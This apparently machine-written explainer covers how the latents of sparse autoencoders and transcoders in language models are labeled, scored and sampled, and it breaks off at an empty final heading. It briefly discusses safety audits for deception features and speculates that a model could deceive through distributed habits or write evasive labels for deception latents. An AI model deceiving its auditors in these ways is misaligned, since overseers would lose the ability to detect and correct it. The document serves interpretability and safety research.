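# Sampled, prioritized and on-demand labeling of the features inside language models

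## What a feature label is and how one is made

A feature label is a short description, in ordinary language, of one small component of what happens inside a language model. One example is "References to density in various contexts," from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs the internal components of open models. For every token of text (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a model produces a long vector of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Nobody can tell by looking at several thousand numbers that they encode a remark about density, so labels matter to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

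Individual neurons are poor candidates for labeling because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its text than it has neurons, with each property corresponding to a direction in the space of activations, or a particular mix of many neurons. These directions can overlap slightly without much confusion because most properties are rare and only a few are present at any one token. A single neuron would then be hard to interpret because it takes part in many mixes at once.

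### From activations to latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to undo the mixing. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each unit in a much longer list. These units are the latents, and the full set is the dictionary. For latent i the number is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is a vector of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector. It holds one direction dᵢ for each latent and adds these up, each multiplied by its latent's activation:

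x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training reduces both the error in the rebuilt vector and a penalty that grows with the total activation of the latents or, in newer designs, with the number of active latents. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse, so for a given token nearly every fᵢ is zero, and the few nonzero values show which latents make up the vector and how much each contributes.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. The largest dictionary has 34 million latents, yet on average fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors still captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals. A latent's activation frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active, and it is usually tiny. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language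 Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most latents in dictionaries for two open models were active in less than 0.1 percent of the text used.

"Latent" and "feature" are often used interchangeably, and Anthropic's papers generally use "feature" for both. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which presents Google's suite of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, reserves "latent" for the direction that the autoencoder learned and "feature" for the concept that the language model itself is supposed to represent. The distinction is useful because training rewards a latent for helping to rebuild activations sparsely, and whether the latent also corresponds to a feature has to be tested. A label can accurately describe a latent that matches nothing the model uses.

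A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but instead of reconstructing its input, it reads the input of an MLP layer, the block of neurons that processes each token separately, and learns to produce that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argue in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this makes it easier to trace how latents affect one another through a model. Leaving attention aside, an early latent's contribution to a later one is the early latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed by the weights. Transcoder latents do not seem harder to describe than SAE latents. When the same team examined 50 random latents of each kind without knowing which were which, they found a clear pattern in 41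 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea to a whole model. Each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*).

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that in late layers, a substantial fraction of the active latents closely match single MLP neurons. Only these latents had a stable counterpart in the underlying layer. The others varied more between training runs and moved less from their random initialization. The labels for a whole transcoder therefore probably describe a mix of features the model has and artifacts of the transcoder's training run.

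### One latent, step by step

Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline that is typical of current practice. One example is latent 209 in their dictionary of about 131,000 latents for layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B.

Describing a latent requires first finding where it is active. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma in stretches of 256 tokens, passed the activations through the SAE, and recorded which latents were active on which tokens and how strongly. Some latents are never active in such a sample, so the pipeline has no examples from which to label them. For latent 209, the researchers drew 40 excerpts of 32 tokens from this record, each containing at least one token on which the latent was active.

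The excerpts went to an explainer model, in this case Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with the active tokens between special marks and the activation strengths listed after each excerpt. The model was instructed to describe concisely what the marked tokens have in common, and its description became the label.

The label depends a good deal on which 40 excerpts the explainer is given. From the strongest activations of latent 209, Llama produced a label about "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or shields one thing from another in physical, chemical or digital settings. From excerpts drawn across the whole range of activation strengths, it produced a clumsier label that covers buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The second label scored better, apparently because the latent responds to the spelling as well as the idea, which can't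 be seen from the strongest excerpts alone.

The best-known latent has the same problem. Templeton and colleagues found it in Claude 3 Sonnet, and it is called the Golden Gate Bridge latent because its strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge. Its weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical reading notes, objects that most of the time this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives a false sense of security. The objection is fair, but it applies more to labeling from top excerpts than to labels in general.

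Drawing excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths did somewhat better on average across a test set of more than 500 latents, but it can also produce a worse label. For latent 293 in layer 32, Llama wrote a nearly uninformative label about prepositions, articles and possessive words when given excerpts from the whole range, and a clear one about food and leftovers when given the strongest excerpts.

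### Scoring the label

A label is a guess, and the pipeline tests it by using it as a classifier. A second model, the scorer, receives the label and a set of excerpts and has to identify which ones activate the latent without being told. Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts on which the latent is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it is not.

In the detection test, the scorer reads five excerpts at a time, in shuffled order, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each depending on whether the latent should be active anywhere in it. In the fuzzing test, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the right ones. To make wrong examples, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, takes excerpts where the latent is active and marks randomly chosen inactive tokens, about as many as a correct example would have marked. Random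 guessing gives 0.5 on either test, and random labels scored a median of 0.51. For the buffer latent, the label that mentions Buffy scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the tidier label scored 0.80 and 0.74.

The two tests can disagree sharply, which is a reason to run both. Another latent in layer 8 has a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scores 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer can match a marked "is" to the label, but only 0.43 on detection, because so many sentences contain such a verb that the label barely helps identify the right ones.

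Neither test penalizes slightly broad labels much. EleutherAI's example is a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. The narrow label loses points because the scorer will miss the cases with "won't". The broad label may not lose any, because randomly chosen excerpts will rarely contain "stop" in other contexts. The test would be harder if it included excerpts that resemble the active cases but don't activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking these from latents with similar decoder directions, but random excerpts remain the default. A high detection score is therefore good evidence that a label includes the cases where the latent is active, but weaker evidence that it excludes similar cases where the latent is inactive.

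Simulation scoring is the older method. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for neurons, and OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The scorer reads the label and predicts how active the neuron will be at every token of an excerpt, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This is harder for the scorer than detection or fuzzing and uses at least five times as many tokens. The extra work appears to add little for latents, which are inactive almost everywhere, so the task is mostly to find the few active tokens. When people rated 81 labels by hand, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

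All of these tests concern the text a latent responds to, but some latents are easier to describe by what they cause. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma that makes the model more likely to produce words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. For such latents, they show the explainer which next words become more likely when they increase the latent's activation. They then check whether the label fits text the model writes with the activation increased better than text it writes without the increase.

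### What repeats and what does not

Some steps are done once for all the latents in a dictionary, namely training the SAE or transcoder, picking a text sample, running the model over it and storing the activations. For example, the Neuronpedia page for a latent labeled "URLs or website references in the text" lists a sample of 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, and the same prompts are used for all 16,384 latents in that dictionary.

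Each latent needs its own excerpt selection, explainer call and scorer call. Scoring a label takes far more input tokens than writing one. For the explainer, forty excerpts of 32 tokens come to about 1,300 input tokens plus instructions, whereas detection over 100 excerpts takes roughly 17,000 and fuzzing nearly 20,000, although much of that is a fixed prompt that a provider can cache. Labeling fewer latents reduces only this repeated work. A team that wants descriptions of ten latents still needs a dictionary and a pass over a large body of text to find where those ten are active.

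The possible savings depend on the size of the dictionary. The one on that Neuronpedia page is among the smaller ones and covers one layer of a small model. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs at three points in every layer of its models, most with 16,000 or about 260,000 latents and some with a million. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents per layer. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet alone, and Ameisen and colleagues built cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku with between 300,000 and 30 million latents in total. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the 30-million version for its case studies of that model.

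To label all 30 million latents from 40 excerpts each, an explainer would have to read about 38 billion tokens, before any scoring. Some of that reading would be redundant across layers. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) notes that SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, tend to learn very similar latents at neighboring layers. And only on the order of a hundred latents in a cross-layer transcoder are active on any one token.

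Researchers deal with these numbers in four ways. Full coverage means writing a label for every latent in advance, so that anyone can later search the dictionary in words. Random sampling means labeling or judging a small random set of latents to estimate how interpretable the whole dictionary is. Prioritized labeling means concentrating on latents selected by their link to a behavior or by a ranking, such as those in an attribution graph, which maps the latents that contributed to one output on one prompt. On-demand labeling means writing a label only when someone asks about a particular latent, as Neuronpedia does when a visitor presses the "Generate" button on a latent's page.

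## The case for labeling every latent

Full coverage is the most expensive of the four approaches, and its supporters justify the expense mainly by a goal that partial labeling cannot reach. Safety researchers would like to show that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. Behavioral tests cannot show this because they cover only the situations that someone thought to test. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggested going through the model's features instead. If researchers could list all of them, they could make claims about every feature in the model, and such claims can rule behaviors out. This idea is usually called enumerative safety.

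*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains that ordinary evaluation falls short for safety because it usually measures average performance over some range of inputs. The safety worry is the worst case, which may occur on inputs that look nothing like the training data, and nobody can check every possible input. A complete set of features would be a finite list that covers, in some sense, everything the model does, though Olah called this a "vague, highly speculative idea".

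Elhage and colleagues expected the list to include a deception feature. A model that represents the world has to represent bad behavior too, just as a person can know what a lie is without telling one. Their intended claim was that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the chains of features through which a model produces particular outputs. Checking that would require both a label for every feature and a map of how the features affect one another.

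A list of features must be complete to support a claim about every feature. Elhage and colleagues also considered analyzing a model on one narrow kind of text at a time, which might be easier. They doubted this would be enough, since safety claims have to hold for all text, including kinds the model never saw in training. The same doubt applies to any method that labels only the latents active on a chosen set of prompts.

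### Searching and comparing by label

Other arguments for full coverage do not depend on the list being complete. The most practical one is that people can search labels. An auditor who suspects that a model hides things from its users may have no prompt that brings the behavior out, but can still search the labels for "deception". The search engine can rank labels by closeness of meaning, so it would also find labels about concealment or lying.

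A full catalog may also correct the auditor's assumptions. Olah warns that people who look for a particular thing inside a network tend to find it, whether or not it is there. His example is an image classifier with a dog-head detector. The layer before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a simple classifier trained on that layer will find what looks like a dog-head detector because those parts together predict a dog's head so well. A dictionary would also not have started from the wrong assumption made by researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello. Templeton and colleagues recall that the researchers first looked for a representation of black and white pieces, but the network represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

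A basic weakness of search is that a hit proves little. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself, such as how it felt, and the most active latents included ones for ghosts and for AI that escapes human control. They cautioned that this did not imply malicious goals. The model might use a latent about dangerous AI when it explains that its makers trained it to be harmless. An auditor who found that latent by its label would learn that the model represents the idea, but would still have to find out when the latent is active and what it does.

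Labels also make it possible to compare dictionaries. Latent 209 in one dictionary is unrelated to latent 209 in another, but two labels about percent signs are easy to match. Olah hoped that many features would be universal, meaning that they recur in different networks, because work on one model would then carry over to the next. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page lets a user search labels across the whole site or limit the search to one release, one model or selected dictionaries. This could help someone follow a concept through the layers of one model, or check whether two companies' models both have a latent for it. Two latents can share a label and still have different effects, so a match is a reason to look more closely.

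### The label databases

Several large databases of this kind already exist. OpenAI's labels for the neurons of GPT-2, which OpenAI described as imperfect, were an early one. In the most thorough attempt on a modern model, Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce labeled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). Each neuron received two labels, one for positive activations and one for negative, because the two often occur on different text.

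Transluce searched a million real chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text for the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned for the task, then wrote 25 candidate labels for each direction of each neuron, about 23 million in all. A second fine-tuned model scored each candidate by simulation, as OpenAI had done for GPT-2, and the highest-scoring label for each direction went into the database.

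For comparison, a human expert labeled 100 randomly chosen neurons using the same excerpts. The expert could see the score and revise, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. On held-out excerpts, the automated labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, and the expert's averaged 0.55. The team had trained the scoring model on similar automated labels, so it repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 70B model as the scorer. The automated labels still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. Labeling every neuron at the expert's pace would take about 27,500 hours, while the automated run cost roughly $21,000.

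The comparison is less favorable than it looks, because most of the excerpts used for scoring were among those that activated the neuron most strongly. Choi and colleagues say that the behavior they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, which the labels might not describe. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, which superposition could explain. Transluce's list is complete in a way that no SAE's can be, because a model has a fixed number of neurons. But each neuron may take part in many features, so labeling every neuron does not label every feature.

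Dictionaries have cleaner units, but there is no way to know how many are missing. Paulo and colleagues released their SAE labels along with their pipeline, partly to help existing collections. The largest collection is Neuronpedia, which advertises a search over 50 million latents and other vectors. Users can search by the meaning of the labels or run a text through a model to see which vectors are active. Anyone can download the labels.

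Olah had a more general worry about databases that AI systems write. If auditors rely on one model to tell them whether another is safe, they need some reason to trust the first. He expected many ways around this problem to make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. In an extreme case, a model might write evasive labels for latents about deception. Careless labels for unfamiliar concepts seem more likely, and they would be just as hard to notice among millions of entries.

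### How much of the newest dictionaries has labels

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 with the phrase "Full coverage at scale", meaning that it had trained dictionaries for the entire Gemma 3 family. The labels came separately, through Neuronpedia, and cover far less.

Neither Google nor Neuronpedia gives the share of latents with labels, but a rough upper limit can be calculated. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google's post for researchers, lists what the company provides for every layer of ten models: SAEs at three points and two kinds of transcoder, each in two widths and at two levels of sparsity. The models are two versions each of five sizes, and the five sizes have 188 layers between them. That comes to about 1.05 billion latents, not counting the extra dictionaries for selected layers. In January, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*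 (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reported that users could browse and search just over 64 million of them on Neuronpedia, with some labels still to come. At most about 6 percent of the latents could therefore have had a label there at the time.

This figure makes the coverage look somewhat worse than it is. Many of the billion latents come from dictionaries that describe the same activations at different sparsities, and a user might need only one dictionary from each such set. If we count only one sparsity level and one kind of transcoder, about 420 million latents remain, and 64 million is 15 percent of that. However, a latent with a page on Neuronpedia does not necessarily have a label. The 64 million latents for Gemma 3 alone exceed the 50 million that the site advertises for its whole search, so the advertised number may be old, or some of the pages may not be searchable by label.

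Among other recent models, Neuronpedia's catalog includes dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, but gives no label counts for them. For Llama 3.3 70B, it has labels for only one dictionary, at layer 50.

Labels also go out of date. Late in 2025 Neuronpedia switched to a new prompt, designed for reasoning models, and rewrote many of its older labels for Gemma 2. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, the new labels cover five layers each of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter base models and three layers of the 9-billion-parameter chat model. Labels elsewhere in those models did not change, so a search across layers can compare labels from two different explainers.

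A label can also be in the database without anyone having tested it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled one Gemma 3 latent on Neuronpedia "at least 6 months", and the page shows "No Scores" under the label. A search by meaning will return that label as readily as one that passed every test.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Even if every latent in a dictionary were labeled and every label tested, the labels would describe only what the dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues measured this limit for Claude 3 Sonnet by checking whether their dictionaries had latents for particular concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude write a label for each. A person then judged whether any of the labels referred specifically to the concept.

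The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but they covered only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

Whether a dictionary includes a concept depends largely on how often the concept appears in the training text. Templeton and colleagues tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and found a similar pattern in all of them. If N is the number of latents that are ever active, a dictionary becomes more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reaches a little under 1/N. About 65 percent of the latents in the 34-million dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so N was only about 12 million. By this rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents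 to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The team thought it was quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and estimated that finding them in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model. The dictionary is therefore a bigger obstacle to enumerating features than the labels are.

A model may represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining several broader features. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. The dictionary may therefore capture the activations well while a search of its labels misses the concept. An auditor who searched for a borough without its own latent would find nothing, even though the model has plenty of information about it. The same could happen with a dangerous concept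 that the dictionary splits among several latents with harmless labels.

Chance also affects which latents an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each had about 33,000 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The researchers paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, each time making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

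Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and on average about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

The team labeled every latent in two of the dictionaries and ran the detection test on the labels. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many of the unmatched latents, which the team calls orphans, also scored well, which suggests that they aren't just noise. One orphan had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. If the team had trained only the second dictionary, a search for court citations might have missed a feature that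 the first one represents clearly.

Disagreement between seeds depends on the SAE's design. Older SAEs, which penalize total activation, agreed more than newer ones that allow a fixed number of active latents, and earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries had found over 90 percent overlap. Longer training also increased overlap. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which is a problem for enumerative safety because enlarging the dictionary is the obvious way to capture missing features such as the boroughs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but should not be taken for an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

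### The strong feature hypothesis

Better dictionaries might fix these problems if a complete list of features exists, as enumerative safety assumes. This requires that everything a model represents corresponds to a direction in its activations, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. Critics call this the strong feature hypothesis. They accept the weaker claim that models represent many things as directions, which has plenty of evidence behind it. The success of SAEs at finding such directions does not establish the stronger claim.

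One objection is that there may be no fixed set of simple concepts to list. "Dog" could be one feature or a group of features for breeds. If a model represents three colors and three shapes separately, it has six features, but a large enough dictionary could have a latent for each of the nine combinations. It could even have a latent for every piece of text in its training data. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary and eleven narrower ones in their largest. The extra detail may come partly from the model and partly from the dictionary's size.

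Some features may also make sense only as part of the computation that uses them. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and it depends on the counter's value even though that value describes nothing in the input. If a language model has something similar, an explainer given only text excerpts will probably write a poor label for it, or a confident but wrong one.

The most serious objection for safety is that a system can act on a reason or goal that it doesn't represent anywhere. A chess program that searches millions of positions may choose a move because of the whole search, with no single value inside it that stands for the reason. Bacteria behave as though they were trying to spread their genes, yet nothing in them represents that goal. A language model might similarly deceive people reliably through many small habits, none of which anyone would label "deception", and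 a perfect list of its features would not reveal the deception. Nobody has shown that present models deceive in this way, but the possibility alone undermines the guarantee that enumerative safety is meant to provide.

Supporters of full coverage can reply that an incomplete list still helps find problems, even though it can't rule them out. A search for bad behavior needs only some of the relevant features to exist as directions, which the weaker claim already allows. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for scam emails in their incomplete dictionary. When they raised its activation far above normal, Claude wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. Choi and colleagues report that people using their neuron labels traced known failures of Llama to previously unnoticed false associations.

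This reply is a good defense of dictionaries and neuron databases in general, but a weaker defense of labeling everything in them. Templeton and colleagues report that finding the latents relevant to a given purpose typically takes one or a few well-chosen prompts. Transluce's users began with failures they already knew about. An auditor with a suitable prompt or a known failure can label just the latents that the prompt or failure activates. Labeling every latent has the clearest advantage when the auditor has neither, and these examples do not test that case.

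## Measuring a dictionary from a random sample

Some questions about a dictionary can be answered without labeling every latent. A team that has just trained an SAE may want to know what share of its latents a person could understand, or whether that share is higher than in the previous SAE. The team can estimate this by labeling a few hundred or a thousand latents chosen at random, much as pollsters survey a sample of voters.

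### How much error a sample leaves

Suppose a team draws n latents at random, labels them, and counts a latent as explainable if its label passes some test. If a share p of them pass, the standard error, or typical distance between the sample's share and the dictionary's true share, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95 percent of random samples, the share of explainable latents is within 1.96 standard errors of the dictionary's true share. If 700 of 1,000 sampled latents are explainable, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval is 70 percent plus or minus 2.8 points. If 70 of 100 are explainable, the interval widens to 70 percent plus or minus 9 points, or 61 to 79 percent.

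The formula does not include the size of the dictionary. Strictly, drawing n latents without repeats from a dictionary of N multiplies the error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), but this factor is close to 1 unless the sample is a sizable part of the dictionary. For 1,000 latents out of 16,384, it narrows the margin from 2.84 points to 2.75. For 1,000 out of 30 million, the change is negligible. With that larger dictionary, the explainer reads about 1.3 million tokens for the sample, instead of 38 billion for every latent.

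Halving the error takes four times as many labels. Estimating a 70 percent share to within one point would take about 8,000 latents from a large dictionary. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the explainer writes poor labels for latents that a better one could describe, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

### Samples rated by people and by models

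In 2023, Bricken and colleagues examined a dictionary of 4,096 latents from a single-layer model. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, did a blinded rating of 412 ranges of activation strength, taken from 162 latents and ordinary neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. A small sample is enough to detect a gap that wide, but this one would give a poor estimate of the share of latents that are interpretable, because several ranges from one latent are not independent observations. Even a sample of 162 latents would leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points around an estimate of 70 percent.

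Transluce's expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, 100 latents would take six hours and 1,000 would take 60. *DECODE* (2026) notes that studies typically inspect around a hundred latents by hand, from dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used 56. Its raters had to spot the one excerpt that did not activate a latent among several that did. They were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. One latent in seven scored below 30 percent, but with only 56 latents, the margin of error on that share is about 9 percentage points.

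Samples can be larger when a language model does the rating. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) scored about 200 latents per dictionary. For *Llama Scope* (2024), GPT-4o rated 128 random latents from each of six dictionaries, 768 in all. It rated about 10 percent as not interpretable, and a manual check of some of the latents also found about 10 percent. *Llama Scope* found no significant difference in this share between two SAE designs, but with only 384 latents per design, it could easily have missed a gap of three or four percentage points.

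### The SAEBench protocol

The most common procedure now comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs. For the automated interpretability score, *SAEBench* runs 2 million tokens through the model and picks 1,000 latents at random from those that are not dead. GPT-4o-mini labels each latent from excerpts that activate it. Some are the strongest examples, and *SAEBench* samples others with probability proportional to their activation.

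The same model then takes a form of the detection test on 14 new excerpts. Two are among the strongest examples, two come from the activation-weighted draw, and ten are random text. The latent's score is the fraction of correct predictions, and the dictionary's score is the average over the 1,000 latents. This takes about nine minutes for a dictionary of 16,000 latents on one consumer graphics card.

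A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80 percent of the latents are explainable. Random text rarely activates a given latent, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right on about ten of the 14 excerpts and score 0.71. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a dictionary with random weights, adjusted so that the usual number of latents were active on each token. It scored 0.69, while the trained dictionary scored 0.79.

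Papers that adopt the protocol often change it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) evaluated 1,000 latents per dictionary but reported the average over a random 100 of them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) used Qwen3-32B as both explainer and judge, and lists a test set with ten activation-weighted excerpts and two random ones. A judge that always answered "yes" would score well on that mix. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the judge, the text and the mix of excerpts match.

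### Comparing dictionaries and following training

SAEBench reports an average score rather than a share, so its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across latents. The formula doesn't depend on dictionary size either. Chanin tested this on four dictionaries of 16,000 to 65,000 latents, scoring each one five times with a new random sample of 1,000 latents. For every dictionary, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.004 across the five samples. In a separate test with samples of 200 latents, the standard deviation was about 0.010, roughly what the formula predicts.

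Some of this variation comes from the judge, whose output can differ between runs. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 latents for all five runs on the largest dictionary, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, so most of the variation there came from the choice of latents. On a smaller dictionary, the standard deviation stayed at 0.003. Five runs are too few to separate the two sources precisely.

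Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference between two dictionaries scored once each at 0.016. The gap between a trained dictionary and a random one is larger than that, but many proposed improvements to SAEs are smaller.

A bigger sample would not fully solve this problem, because two dictionaries trained the same way can also score differently. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, with three random seeds for each, and checked 34 metrics. Only seven showed differences between the variants beyond chance, and automated interpretability was not one of them. A team can use a sample to compare two dictionaries, but to show that one training method is better, it has to train several dictionaries with each method.

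Sampling also works for tracking one dictionary through training. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated checkpoints from the start of training up to 500 million tokens and found that most of the improvement in many of their metrics came in the first 50 million. A team can reduce noise by scoring the same latents at every checkpoint, provided each latent keeps roughly the same meaning. Chanin suggests choosing latents in a reproducible way that also carries over between training runs. That may be difficult, because Paulo and Belrose found many latents in one run that were missing from another.

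### Counting latents or counting activations

So far every latent has counted equally. Whether it should depends on the question, and weighting latents differently can change a dictionary's score a great deal. In a 2025 progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that uniform averages can mislead because they are barely affected by latents that are active very often and hard to interpret. In their extreme case, a dictionary would get an excellent uniform score because nearly all its latents respond to particular pairs of tokens, even though a few uninterpretable latents reconstruct the rest of the activations.

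A less extreme, invented example shows the size of the effect:

| Group | Latents | Activation frequency | Explainable | Active on an average token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 10,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 10 |
| Frequent | 100 | 20% | 10% | 20 |

Counting each latent once, 9,010 of the 10,100 latents are explainable, or 89 percent. But on an average token, 30 latents are active and only 11 of them are explainable, nine uncommon and two frequent. That is 37 percent. The second figure is the frequency-weighted share, in which each latent counts in proportion to its activation frequency:

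weighted share = (q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + …) / (q₁ + q₂ + …)

Here qᵢ is the latent's activation frequency, and sᵢ is 1 if the latent is explainable and 0 if not. If sᵢ is a score instead, the same formula gives a weighted average score. Readers need the uniform share to know how many entries in a searchable catalog have usable labels, and the weighted share if they plan to read the latents active on a prompt.

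Smith and colleagues saw this in real dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a chat version of Gemma 2. They compared several SAE designs at different levels of sparsity. The uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but frequency-weighted average interpretability fell for nearly all the designs as more latents were active on each token. Within individual dictionaries, scores fell as activation frequency rose. They recommend reporting both averages. They also caution that a low score does not prove that a latent is a defect, because frequent latents might represent something meaningful that nobody has yet described.

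### Sampling by frequency band

Weighting makes an estimate from a uniform sample less precise. A sample of 1,000 latents from the invented dictionary would include only about ten frequent ones, and those ten would carry two-thirds of the weight. If one more of them were explainable, the weighted share would rise by nearly seven points. The 95 percent interval for that share would be roughly plus or minus 12 points.

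Stratified sampling avoids this. The team sorts the latents into bands by activation frequency, which it already knows from running text through the model, and draws a chosen number from each band. It then multiplies each band's explainable share by the band's weight W and adds up the results. W is the band's share of all latents if the team wants the uniform figure, and its share of all activations if it wants the weighted one. The standard error is

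SE = √(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …)

In the example, the team could label all 100 frequent latents and 900 of the others. This still takes 1,000 labels, but it removes sampling error from the frequent band and cuts the margin on the weighted share from about 12 points to less than one. The same labels give the uniform share to within about two points. Bands must cover the whole dictionary to give an estimate for all of it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model of protein structure, drew 50 latents from each of three bands, but the bands covered only the 20th to 60th percentiles of activation frequency.

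Bands can reflect how strongly latents activate as well as how often. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) sorted latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. They sampled more than 28,000 latents from over 600 dictionaries. For each latent, a judge read the label and tried to rank three excerpts by activation strength, which a random guess would get right one time in six. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8 percent on average, and the rest scored 64.1 percent.

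That gap is much smaller than in the invented example, and it varied with the type of SAE. For one common type, the most dominant quarter scored 61.5 percent and the least dominant 69.9, while two other types showed no significant gap. The sample has fewer than 50 latents per dictionary, so the evidence comes from the pattern across hundreds of dictionaries, not from any single one. The average gap remained when Zhang and Wang matched latents for activation frequency, which suggests that weighting by frequency alone would miss part of it.

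### Latents that never enter the sample

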